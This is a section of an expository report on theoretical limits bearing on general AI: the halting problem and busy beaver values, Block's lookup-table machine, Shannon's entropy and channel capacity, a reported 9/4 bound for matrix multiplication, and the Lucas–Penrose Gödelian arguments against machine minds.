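Turing's main argument for his definition of computability starts with a person doing a calculation on squared paper. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. We can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing also assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar for the person to tell apart. Each step then depends on one of finitely many states and a limited number of symbols, so a machine with a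 fixed table of instructions can reproduce it. Someone who rejects the Church-Turing thesis needs a mechanical method that doesn't break down into steps like these. A claim about ordinary software doesn't depend on the thesis, since a Turing machine can run any such program.

The theorem proves one of the claims about general AI from earlier in this report, that no program succeeds at every task, because solving the halting problem is a task. It therefore rules out universal intelligence in the strongest sense, but not a program that succeeds at every computable task, since the halting problem isn't computable. It would rule out human-level AI only if people could solve the halting problem for all programs, and nobody has shown that they can. Some philosophers and scientists have used Gödel's theorem to argue that mathematicians can outdo any program, and a later section examines that argument.

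### Answers to particular cases

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular program halts, or even from deciding this for every program in a large class.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game called the busy beaver. It involves Turing machines that have $n$ internal states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of 0s. Of the machines that eventually halt, the one that runs longest takes $S(n)$ steps. No algorithm can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, we could solve a version of the halting problem by running any of these $n$-state machines for $S(n)$ steps, because a machine that was still going would never halt.

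Some individual values of $S$ can still be proved. By 1989 mathematicians had proved that $S(1)$ to $S(4)$ are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and that year Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of $S(4)$, predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number was $S(5)$. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

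A five-state machine's table has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or one of 20 instructions, so there are $21^{10}$ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Many of these differ only in the names of their states or in instructions the machine never reaches. The collaboration left out such duplicates, which reduced the number to 181,385,789, and ran the remaining machines through a series of programs called deciders, each of which outputs "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown".

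Most of the deciders that prove a machine runs forever resemble the domino argument in the previous section. They search for a set of situations that includes the starting one and none in which the machine halts, and that the machine can never leave. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating loop only after more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the whole argument, including that the list of machines was complete.

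The problem is much harder with six states. A six-state machine called Antihydra works through a sequence that starts at 8. An even number $x$ is followed by $3x/2$ and an odd one by $(3x-1)/2$, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, ... The machine halts only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers came up like coin tosses, the chance of this ever happening would be about $5\times10^{-224394395}$, but when Blanchard and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it never would. They jokingly predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of $S(6)$.

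Other machines encode famous problems. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one with 744 states halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Turing thought people might be able to find any given number of answers to a related question, which machines print digits forever, but "not by a uniform process". He thought they would eventually need "an essentially new method" to get further.

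### Machines with finite memory

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. This makes the halting problem solvable for any particular computer that runs without further input. Suppose that everything that affects the computer's next step, including its place in the program, fits into 10 bits. Then it has only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have been in some state twice, because the starting state and the 1,024 that followed make 1,025. From a repeated state it will do exactly what it did the first time, so it will loop forever. We can therefore find out whether it ever halts by running it for 1,024 steps.

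A machine with $n$ bits of memory must stop or repeat a state within $2^n$ steps. For one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, that is about $10^{2466}$ steps, so checking for a repeated state is correct in principle but takes too long to be useful. Better methods may exist for a particular program, as they did for the five-state machines.

The problem becomes undecidable again if we ask whether a program would halt with no limit on its memory. Any program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory, so this is the original halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a similar distinction about checking whether an AI system is safe in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The question is decidable for one fixed finite machine, although it may be intractable, but no algorithm can settle it when the guarantee has to hold for all finite machines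 at once.

Hilbert's problem also becomes decidable if the length of the proof is limited. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) discusses a 1956 letter from Gödel to von Neumann about deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. If the symbols are bits, a computer can answer by checking all $2^n$ strings of that length. With $n=1{,}000$, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. Gödel saw that a much faster method would let machines take over most of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, even though Hilbert's original problem is undecidable.

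### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

The proof also assumes that $H$ always gives a definite answer. Suppose that $H$ can also output "don't know", and that $D$ stops when $H$ does so. Running $D$ on itself then no longer leads to a contradiction, because $H$ can output "don't know" and $D$ can stop without making $H$ wrong. A checker that always outputs "don't know" is never wrong either, so a checker's usefulness depends on how often it can give a correct, definite answer.

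Software engineers use such checkers to find programs that would hang. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 programs from an international competition for these tools. The task was to determine whether each program stops on every possible input. A correct "stops" earned two points, and a correct "doesn't always stop" earned one if it came with a valid proof. "Unknown" earned nothing, and mistakes lost 16 or 32 points. For each program, the researchers drew ten of a model's answers and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. On this basis, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition. GPT-5's result was "unknown" for only about 3% of the programs.

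These scores don't guarantee that any given answer is correct. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program might not stop, it gave a valid proof only about 41% of the time, and ten matching answers can all be wrong. So the models are useful partly because they are allowed to make mistakes, which relaxes a different condition from allowing "don't know" as an answer.

The halting theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every checker fails on some programs, but those may be programs that nobody has a reason to write. The same caution applies to Rice's theorem, covered in a later section, which extends undecidability to nearly every question about what programs do.

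### Any finite test has a program that passes it

A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. If we ask whether each of ten programs halts, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible lists of answers, and for each list there is a trivial program that prints it. One of these programs prints the correct list. We may not know which one, but computability requires only that such a program exist.

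The same reasoning applies to tests of intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass an hour-long version. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of text in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers checking all of them and keeping those that form a conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine looks up the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks up the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

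Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant until you find out how he does it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, so no purely behavioural test can be enough to establish intelligence.

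One objection is that this reasoning would make every programmed machine unintelligent. Block answers that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, even if people had built those abilities in. His machine is different because somebody had already thought of every joke it makes. A second objection is that the machine works only if the programmers know the maximum length of the test. Block accepts this, but points out that people can't keep up a conversation for five hundred years either.

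The machine also couldn't be built. By Block's rough estimate, an hour of conversation would require about $10^{1500}$ strings. Even a conversation of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters at eight bits each, has about

$$2^{1000}\approx10^{301}$$

possible versions, and the observable universe contains only some $10^{80}$ atoms. This doesn't trouble Block, who needs only a logically possible machine because his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

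The table's size doesn't matter for computability theory either, since the theory puts no limit on how large a program can be. Aaronson uses the table to show that computability theory doesn't prevent computers from passing the Turing test. He assumes, generously, that two people would exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits before one of them was convinced that the other was conscious. A table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to that length is finite, so a program can contain it. The argument also applies to other finite tests of behaviour. Block extends it to a robot by pointing out that sensory input could be rounded off finely enough to make no difference to behaviour, which leaves only finitely many possible experiences in a given time.

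The physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that no computer can match human mathematicians, replied that a list of answers might be right by chance, but that this leaves out how anyone decides which mathematical statements are true. Aaronson finds this unsatisfying because Penrose had set out to find a task that people can do but computers can't. If we have to look inside the computer to see whether it really understands, the argument is no longer about what it can do.

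In Aaronson's view, this leaves two ways to argue that AI is impossible in principle. One is to accept that a program could pass every test of behaviour but deny that this would be enough for a mind. The other is to claim that any program that passed would need astronomical resources, and so couldn't be much more efficient than the giant table. He knew of no compelling evidence for the second claim, and in 2011 he saw little hope of proving it, since computer scientists couldn't prove much simpler statements about the difficulty of computational problems. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him a variant in which an efficient program might exist, but finding it would take astronomical resources. Van Rooij and colleagues make a claim of this kind in their argument about learning from human behaviour, which a later section examines.

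## Shannon's limits on compression and communication

The halting theorem is about whether any algorithm can solve the halting problem, which has a yes-or-no answer. Shannon's limits on compressing files and on sending messages over a noisy line are numbers, and engineers can get very close to them.

The simplest such limit needs only counting. A lossless compressor, such as the kind that makes zip files, shortens a file in a way that lets the user recover the original exactly. Two different files can therefore never have the same compressed version. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only

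$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1$$

shorter ones, counting the empty string. For example, there are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter strings. So for every length, at least one file doesn't get any shorter, whatever the compressor. Large savings are also rare. Fewer than $2^{n-9}$ strings are at least ten bits shorter than $n$, so fewer than one $n$-bit file in 500 can shrink by ten bits or more.

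Compressors are still useful because the files people keep are unusual. English text has many more Es than Qs, and neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A compressor shortens the files people are likely to have and lengthens some others. How much space it can save depends on how likely each file is.

### Entropy

The American mathematician Claude Shannon solved this problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He treated whatever produces a message as a source that chooses symbols one after another with known probabilities. If each choice is independent of the others, the source's entropy is

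$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

bits per symbol, where $p_i$ is the probability of symbol $i$. The quantity $-\log_2 p$ is 1 for a probability of $\tfrac12$, 2 for $\tfrac14$ and 3 for $\tfrac18$, so it is larger for rarer symbols. Entropy is its average.

Shannon's example is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac18$. Its entropy is

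$$H=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac18\cdot3+\tfrac18\cdot3=1.75\text{ bits per symbol.}$$

With a two-bit code for every letter, a thousand letters take 2,000 bits. We can use fewer bits on average by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No letter's code is the beginning of another's, so 0100110 can only mean ABAC. The average length is exactly 1.75 bits, or about 1,750 bits for a thousand letters.

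The source coding theorem states that no lossless code for a source with entropy $H$ can average fewer than $H$ bits per symbol, and that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some lossless code averages fewer than $H+\varepsilon$.

The reason is that nearly all long messages from a source are of one type. A thousand letters from this source will usually include about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. A message with exactly those numbers has probability

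$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{500}\left(\tfrac14\right)^{250}\left(\tfrac18\right)^{250}=2^{-1750}.$$

So roughly $2^{1750}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible messages are likely, and about 1,750 bits are enough to give each likely message its own number. With many fewer bits, there would be too few numbers for all the likely messages. The unlikely messages can have long codes because they rarely occur.

Most sources don't have such convenient probabilities. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, but a code that handles one toss at a time needs at least one bit for each. Encoding many tosses together reduces this. With blocks of $N$ tosses, the average code length under Shannon's method exceeds the entropy by less than $1/N$ of a bit per toss, so blocks of 100 bring the average below 0.48 bits per toss.

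Applying the theorem to real files assumes that they behave like the source it describes. Shannon gives the example of a machine that prints the digits of π. The digits are fixed in advance, so their entropy is zero, and a second machine could compute them at the other end. Encoding them as if they were random would take about 3.3 bits per digit. Shannon also estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only patterns that extend over about eight letters. A program that recognises longer patterns can compress English further without violating the theorem, because it uses better probabilities. Formats such as JPEG and MP3 aren't lossless, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

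### Sending messages through noise

The second limit is about messages that arrive with errors. Suppose a line carries bits in blocks of seven, and each block arrives either intact or with exactly one bit wrong. Any block we send can then arrive in eight forms. Two messages can't share a form if the receiver is always to tell them apart. There are $2^7=128$ strings of seven bits, so a block can carry one of at most $128/8=16$ messages, or four bits.

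A code that Shannon credits to Richard Hamming reaches this limit. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message, and the sender chooses bits 4, 2 and 1 to make these three sums even:

$$x_4+x_5+x_6+x_7,\qquad x_2+x_3+x_6+x_7,\qquad x_1+x_3+x_5+x_7.$$

The message 1011 becomes 0110011. If the sixth bit is flipped, 0110001 arrives, and the sums are 1, 3 and 2. The receiver writes 1 for each odd sum and 0 for each even one. This gives 110, which is six in binary, so the receiver corrects the sixth bit. If the result is 000, there was no error. Hamming's code handles 16 messages, which is the maximum because the counting argument rules out 17.

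Most lines are less tidy. In the binary symmetric channel, a standard model of noise, each bit has the same probability $p$ of arriving wrong, independently of the others, so a block can contain any number of errors. If 1% of bits are wrong, one might guess that 1,000 bits sent convey 990 bits of information. Shannon points out that by this reasoning a line with 50% errors would convey 500, although the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin. The guess ignores the fact that the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. Specifying where the errors are would take

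$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits for each bit sent. Subtracting this gives the channel's capacity,

$$C=1-H(p).$$

For channels in general, capacity is the entropy of what goes in minus the uncertainty that remains about it once we have seen what comes out, for whichever input source makes this difference largest. A 1% error rate gives 919 bits per 1,000 sent, not 990. At 11%,

$$H(0.11)\approx0.11\times3.18+0.89\times0.168\approx0.50,$$

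so the capacity is about half a bit per bit sent.

We can reduce errors from noise by repeating each bit. If we send every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, an 11% error rate falls to about 3.4%, and with five copies it falls to about 1.1%. But each bit sent then carries only a third or a fifth of a bit of the message, and more repetition would lower that rate further. Shannon proved that we don't have to keep lowering the rate, because codes exist that make errors as rare as we like at any fixed rate below capacity. He also proved that no code is reliable at rates above capacity.

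The proof that good codes exist chooses a code at random. Take the channel with 11% errors, and represent each message by a string of $N$ bits chosen by tossing coins. At a rate of $R$ bits of message per bit sent, there are $2^{RN}$ such strings, called codewords. About 11% of the bits will arrive wrong, and there are about $2^{N/2}$ ways for this to happen, so about $2^{N/2}$ strings could plausibly have produced what the receiver sees. One of them is the right codeword. Any other codeword is among them with a probability of only about $2^{N/2}/2^N=2^{-N/2}$, so the expected number of wrong candidates is about

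$$2^{RN}\times2^{-N/2}=2^{(R-1/2)N}.$$

If $R$ is less than a half, this shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. For $R=0.4$ and $N=1{,}000$ it is about $2^{-100}$. The channel may occasionally make far more errors than usual, but that also becomes less likely as codewords get longer. Since randomly chosen codes have a tiny error rate on average, at least one code must have an error rate that low.

The argument for the upper limit is like the one for blocks of seven. Each codeword can arrive in about $2^{N/2}$ likely forms. There are $2^N$ strings, so only about $2^{N/2}$ codewords fit without a lot of overlap. That many codewords can carry about $N/2$ bits of message, or half a bit per bit sent. At a rate of 0.6 bits of message per bit sent, the receiver is left with at least 0.1 bits of uncertainty per bit sent.

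Shannon also showed that the best rate for very long messages is still the capacity, even if we let the receiver choose the wrong message half the time. Trisecting an angle, by contrast, becomes possible if we tolerate a small error.

Shannon's proof gave engineers a target but no practical way to reach it. A receiver for the random code above would have to compare each block with $2^{400}$ codewords. Shannon wrote that, apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had found an explicit series of codes that approached the ideal. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s, but they required too much computation for the computers of the time. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced turbo codes, which needed less than 20% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. By 2001 researchers had used Gallager's idea to get within about 1% of that minimum.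 In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, which provably approach the capacity of channels like the binary symmetric one and are efficient to encode and decode.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Shannon's theorems set limits that no code can beat and show that codes can come arbitrarily close to them. Such a match is rare in the study of computation, where there is often a large gap between the speed of the fastest known method and the proven limit on how fast any method could be. In 2026, OpenAI closed a famous gap of this kind.

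A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications, which is eight for two-by-two matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven. We can cut large matrices into four blocks, and those into four smaller blocks, so the saving builds up and the total falls to about $n^{2.81}$. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest power that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2 because the answer has $n^2$ entries.

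*Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) describes how reaching 2 became a goal for mathematicians. By 2026 the best exponent was still about 2.371, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026). In October, OpenAI proved that $\omega$ is at most $9/4$, or 2.25, using a new approach based on multiplying polynomials. The original proof did not write out an algorithm, but Pass supplied one. Like Shannon's random codes, the algorithm is far from practical, since it reduces the work only for enormous matrices.

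That still left open whether someone could get an exponent below $9/4$. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument could not give a better exponent, but their proof does not rule out other approaches. One of the earlier barriers applied only to a variant of the "laser method" behind the previous records, as *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) notes, and OpenAI's polynomials gave a different starting point.

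In November, OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below $9/4$. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof, which is by contradiction. A faster method would let us repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately. The paper also states that, for every $n \geq 2$, multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For $n=10{,}000$, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of $n^2$, which left an exponent of 2 possible.

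The result explains why no earlier method reached an exponent of 2. Maier suggests that it also explains why they stalled near 2.37, but it doesn't, because there was still room to improve. The limit is higher than the 2 that some people expected, but lower than someone would have guessed by taking the long stall as a sign of a fundamental limit.

### What a theorem about general AI would need

Turing's theorem and Shannon's two theorems have the same basic parts:

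| | Halting | Compression | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a program and its input | a source with known probabilities | a channel with known error probabilities |
| Property or quantity | whether the program halts | average bits per symbol, at least $H$ | reliable bits per use, at most $C$ |
| Class covered | every Turing machine | every lossless code | every code |
| Linking premise | the Church–Turing thesis, for mechanical methods in general | real files behave like the source | real noise behaves like the channel |
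| What stays possible | answers for particular programs; checkers that may say "don't know" | better models of the source; discarding detail | any rate below $C$; a less noisy channel |

A comparable theorem about general AI would first need an agreed definition. Shannon derived his formula for entropy from three plausible requirements, but added that his theory didn't depend on the derivation and that the "real justification" of such definitions lay in their implications. Entropy is useful because it gives the minimum number of bits needed, on average, to encode a source's output. Researchers have proposed formal measures of intelligence, but none has become accepted because its implications proved similarly useful.

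Shannon also made the problem easier by ignoring what messages mean. A telephone company can do this because it has to carry every message accurately, whether or not the message makes sense. It is much less clear what one could ignore about general intelligence and still address the question people are arguing about.

The theorem would also need a mathematical description of the task. Shannon's description includes the possible messages, their probabilities and what counts as an error. For human-level AI, *The Relativity of AGI* includes the equivalents in its notation: the tasks, their frequencies and the standard of performance. The description would have to match real work. Engineers can test Shannon's premise by measuring how many errors a line makes, but there is no equally simple measurement for everything an educated adult does.

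Finally, the argument would have to cover every AI design. Shannon's upper limit on communication doesn't depend on how the sender's equipment works, because it comes from counting the messages a receiver can tell apart. A proof that one way of building AI must fail would resemble Amanov and colleagues' barrier, which left other approaches to matrix multiplication open.

Even then, as with the halting problem, the theorem would rule out human-level AI only if people could exceed the limit. A telegraph clerk who compresses messages by hand, for example, is bound by the same entropy limit as a machine.

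## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that people can exceed a limit that binds every machine. The limit comes from a theorem about mathematical proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Most logicians who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

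A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and exact rules for deriving further statements, called theorems. Gödel's theorem applies to any formal system $F$ that meets three conditions:

- $F$ is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its denial.
- A program could list all of $F$'s axioms and apply its rules, and so could list all of its theorems.
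- $F$ includes a modest amount of arithmetic, with addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

For every such system $F$, there is a true statement of arithmetic, $G(F)$, that $F$ cannot prove. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such system.

To construct $G(F)$, Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. "Proof number $y$ proves statement number $x$" then becomes a relation between two whole numbers, which arithmetic can express. As the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Gödel found a statement, with some number $g$, that is equivalent to

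$$\forall y\;\neg\mathrm{Proof}_F(g,y),$$

or "no number $y$ is the number of a proof in $F$ of statement number $g$". Statement number $g$ is this very statement, so it amounts to "I am not provable in $F$".

Suppose $F$ could prove $G(F)$. That proof would have a number. $F$ can check any particular proof by arithmetic, so it could also prove that such a number exists, which is the denial of $G(F)$. $F$ would then be inconsistent. So a consistent $F$ cannot prove $G(F)$, and $G(F)$ is therefore true, because it is equivalent to the statement that $F$ cannot prove $G(F)$.

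$F$ can carry out this reasoning itself. Writing $\mathrm{Con}(F)$ for "F is consistent", it can prove

$$\mathrm{Con}(F)\rightarrow G(F).$$

If $F$ could also prove $\mathrm{Con}(F)$, it could derive $G(F)$, which we have just ruled out. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and much of the dispute about minds and machines depends on it.

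### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues from the first theorem that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. We can write these down as axioms and rules, so the statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
2. A machine that fully models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
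3. By Gödel's theorem, its system has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone specifies, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Giving the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the improved machine corresponds to a new system, which has a new Gödel sentence. A rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't solve it either, because the machine with that rule also has a Gödel sentence.

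Turing pointed out in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time in this way, and that some other machine could always supply the missing answer. Lucas replies that one at a time is enough, because a mechanist (someone who holds that the mind is a machine) has to name a single machine that matches the mind, and Lucas only has to find a flaw in that one.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) discusses a dilemma posed by the philosopher Judson Webb. If Lucas has a reliable method for finding the flaw in any machine, a machine can use that method too. If he has no such method, it isn't clear why we should believe he will always find the flaw. Lucas answers that people can grasp a style of argument and extend it to new cases without having a complete set of rules.

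Turing's 1939 result shows how much that answer assumes. One can start with Peano arithmetic, add the statement that it is consistent, then add the statement that the new system is consistent, and continue through infinitely many stages and beyond. Turing proved that every true statement of the form "this program never halts" becomes provable at some stage. However, Feferman notes that no algorithm can specify in advance how to continue through all the stages. Lucas says that a mind needs only to take the next step, which is always easy, but nobody has shown that people can recognise every correct way of continuing.

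### Knowing that a system is consistent

Step 4 goes further than Gödel did. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas had confused two claims:

- A person can see that, if $F$ is consistent, $G(F)$ is true.
- If $F$ is consistent, a person can see that $G(F)$ is true.

Gödel's theorem supports only the first claim, a conditional that $F$ can also prove. The argument needs the second claim, which holds only if the person can tell that $F$ is consistent.

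We have good reasons to think that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved that it is, although his proof used an assumption that goes beyond Peano arithmetic. But experts can be wrong about less familiar systems. In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege published a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him by letter that it contained a contradiction. Anyone who had applied Lucas's reasoning to Frege's system would have wrongly concluded that its Gödel sentence, which amounts to "I am not provable", was true. The sentence was false, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including that one.

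Lucas answers that the mechanist must assure him that the machine is consistent, since nobody need take seriously a model of the mind that may be inconsistent. Given that assurance, Lucas can conclude that the Gödel sentence $G(F)$ is true. But this doesn't distinguish him from a computer, because a computer that accepts outside information can use the same assurance to derive $G(F)$ in one more step. Lucas would say that the extra premise makes it a different machine, but he needed that premise too.

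Lucas also suggests asking the mechanist whether the machine would ever affirm its Gödel sentence. If it would, the machine is inconsistent. If it wouldn't, there is something the machine can't prove, so it must be consistent. Lucas says that a mechanist who can't answer should go away and do some more homework. But the mechanist may have no way to find out, because no general method exists for answering such questions. Lucas's question is of the same kind as Turing's printing problem, which is undecidable.

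### A machine that cannot identify its own program

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, tried to work out what does follow from Gödel's theorems. He assumes that a mathematician proves only true statements, and considers a program $W$ that meets three conditions:

- The mathematician can prove that $W$ includes basic arithmetic.
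- The mathematician can prove that everything $W$ proves is also within her own reach.
- $W$ can prove everything the mathematician can.

She can then argue that $W$ is consistent, because she can prove everything it proves and she proves only truths. By the third condition, $W$ can also prove that it is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a system with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency. So no program meets all three conditions.

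Lucas concludes that the third is false, and that the mathematician can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf points out that one of the others could be false instead. The mathematician may be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to identify.

It also matters how much of the program she can see. If she sees only a sealed box and its output, she can't construct its Gödel sentence, even if the box contains a copy of her own program. Lucas objects that a mechanist who won't specify the program isn't really claiming anything, and that other mathematicians could help her if the program were very long. But a claim that some program exists can be true without anybody knowing which program it is. The busy beaver number $S(6)$, for instance, has a definite value even if nobody ever proves what it is. Even having the whole program may not be enough. The engineers who train a large language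 model have all of its billions of parameters, but they can't tell from these whether the model will contradict itself.

In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) accepts that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. One is that a machine is a formal system. Another is that a person can recognise the truth of any machine's Gödel sentence, which neither Gödel nor anyone else has proved.

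### Machines that make mistakes

Turing thought the argument set the wrong standard. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes his remark that Gödel's theorem depends on the machine never making mistakes, "but this is not a requirement for intelligence". In 1950 he added that people often give wrong answers too.

A program could accept a system as consistent if it has been in print for five years and nobody has found a contradiction in it. The program would accept Peano arithmetic and correctly assert the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic. In 1900 it would also have wrongly accepted Frege's system, as Frege did. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this program from doing as well as a person who works in the same way, because neither is limited to the theorems of a single consistent system.

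Calude and colleagues argue that making mistakes doesn't help a machine. They represent a fallible machine as a Turing machine that sometimes tosses a coin to choose its next step, and such machines can compute exactly the same functions as ordinary ones. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Turing, who didn't need a fallible machine to compute anything new, only to match people, who are also fallible.

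Lucas says that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". We withdraw a contradiction when we notice it, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement. In his view, a machine that corrected its mistakes as we do would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. That is right only if the corrections would eventually leave a consistent system, and nobody knows whether this is true of people. A contradiction in people's beliefs also doesn't make them assert everything, because they draw only a few of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. A program can be equally selective. A chatbot's computer does its arithmetic exactly, but the text it produces can still be contradictory.

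Mathematicians as a group can also be wrong for years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives an example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that his argument is about what mathematicians can perceive in principle. Kempe's mistake then doesn't refute the argument, but the conclusion is about an ideal that no working mathematician meets.

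### Penrose's two versions

Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) gives an argument close to Lucas's, but uses Turing's theorem about computations instead of Gödel's. His second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), sets out this kind of argument in detail. Suppose that mathematicians have an algorithm $A$ for showing that programs run forever, and that $A$ is sound, meaning that it stops on a given program and input only if the program runs forever on that input. The method of the halting proof then gives a program that runs forever on its own text, although $A$ never stops when given that program and its text. Anyone who knows that $A$ is sound can work this out.

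Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Because this conclusion covers only algorithms they can know to be sound, it does not rule out Benacerraf's machine, which can't identify its own program.

The 1994 book also contains a new argument, which is meant to do better. Penrose (1996) complained that nearly all of his critics had missed it. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows:

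1. Suppose that the system $F$ captures every method of proof that human beings could use. For short, call this supposition "I am $F$".
2. She trusts her own methods, so on this supposition $F$ is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The system $F'$, which is $F$ with "I am $F$" as an extra axiom, is then sound too.
3. So $G(F')$ is true, and $F'$ can't prove it.
4. But she has just worked out from "I am $F$" that $G(F')$ is true, and $F'$ was supposed to capture everything she could work out from that.
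5. This is a contradiction, so she is not $F$.

The new argument only requires her to suppose that $F$ is her own system and trust her own reasoning, without having to inspect $F$ and establish that it is consistent. Penrose thinks the argument rules out even a system that scientists discovered by studying people, whether or not anybody could prove it sound.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) finds this argument more interesting and novel than the earlier one. He locates its main weakness in step 2, because certainty about one's own soundness alone leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone is certain that she accepts only true sentences, and consider the sentence "I will never accept this sentence". If she accepted it, it would be false, so she concludes that she never will. But then the sentence is true, and she has just proved it, so she accepts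 it. This contradiction arises whether or not she is a machine. If her certainty already leads to a contradiction, the one in step 5 doesn't show that she isn't $F$.

C. H. Whiteley had used a similar sentence against Lucas in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that it is true if Lucas is consistent, but he can't assert it without contradicting himself. So a person can be unable to assert a truth that others can see, which is the flaw Lucas found in machines.

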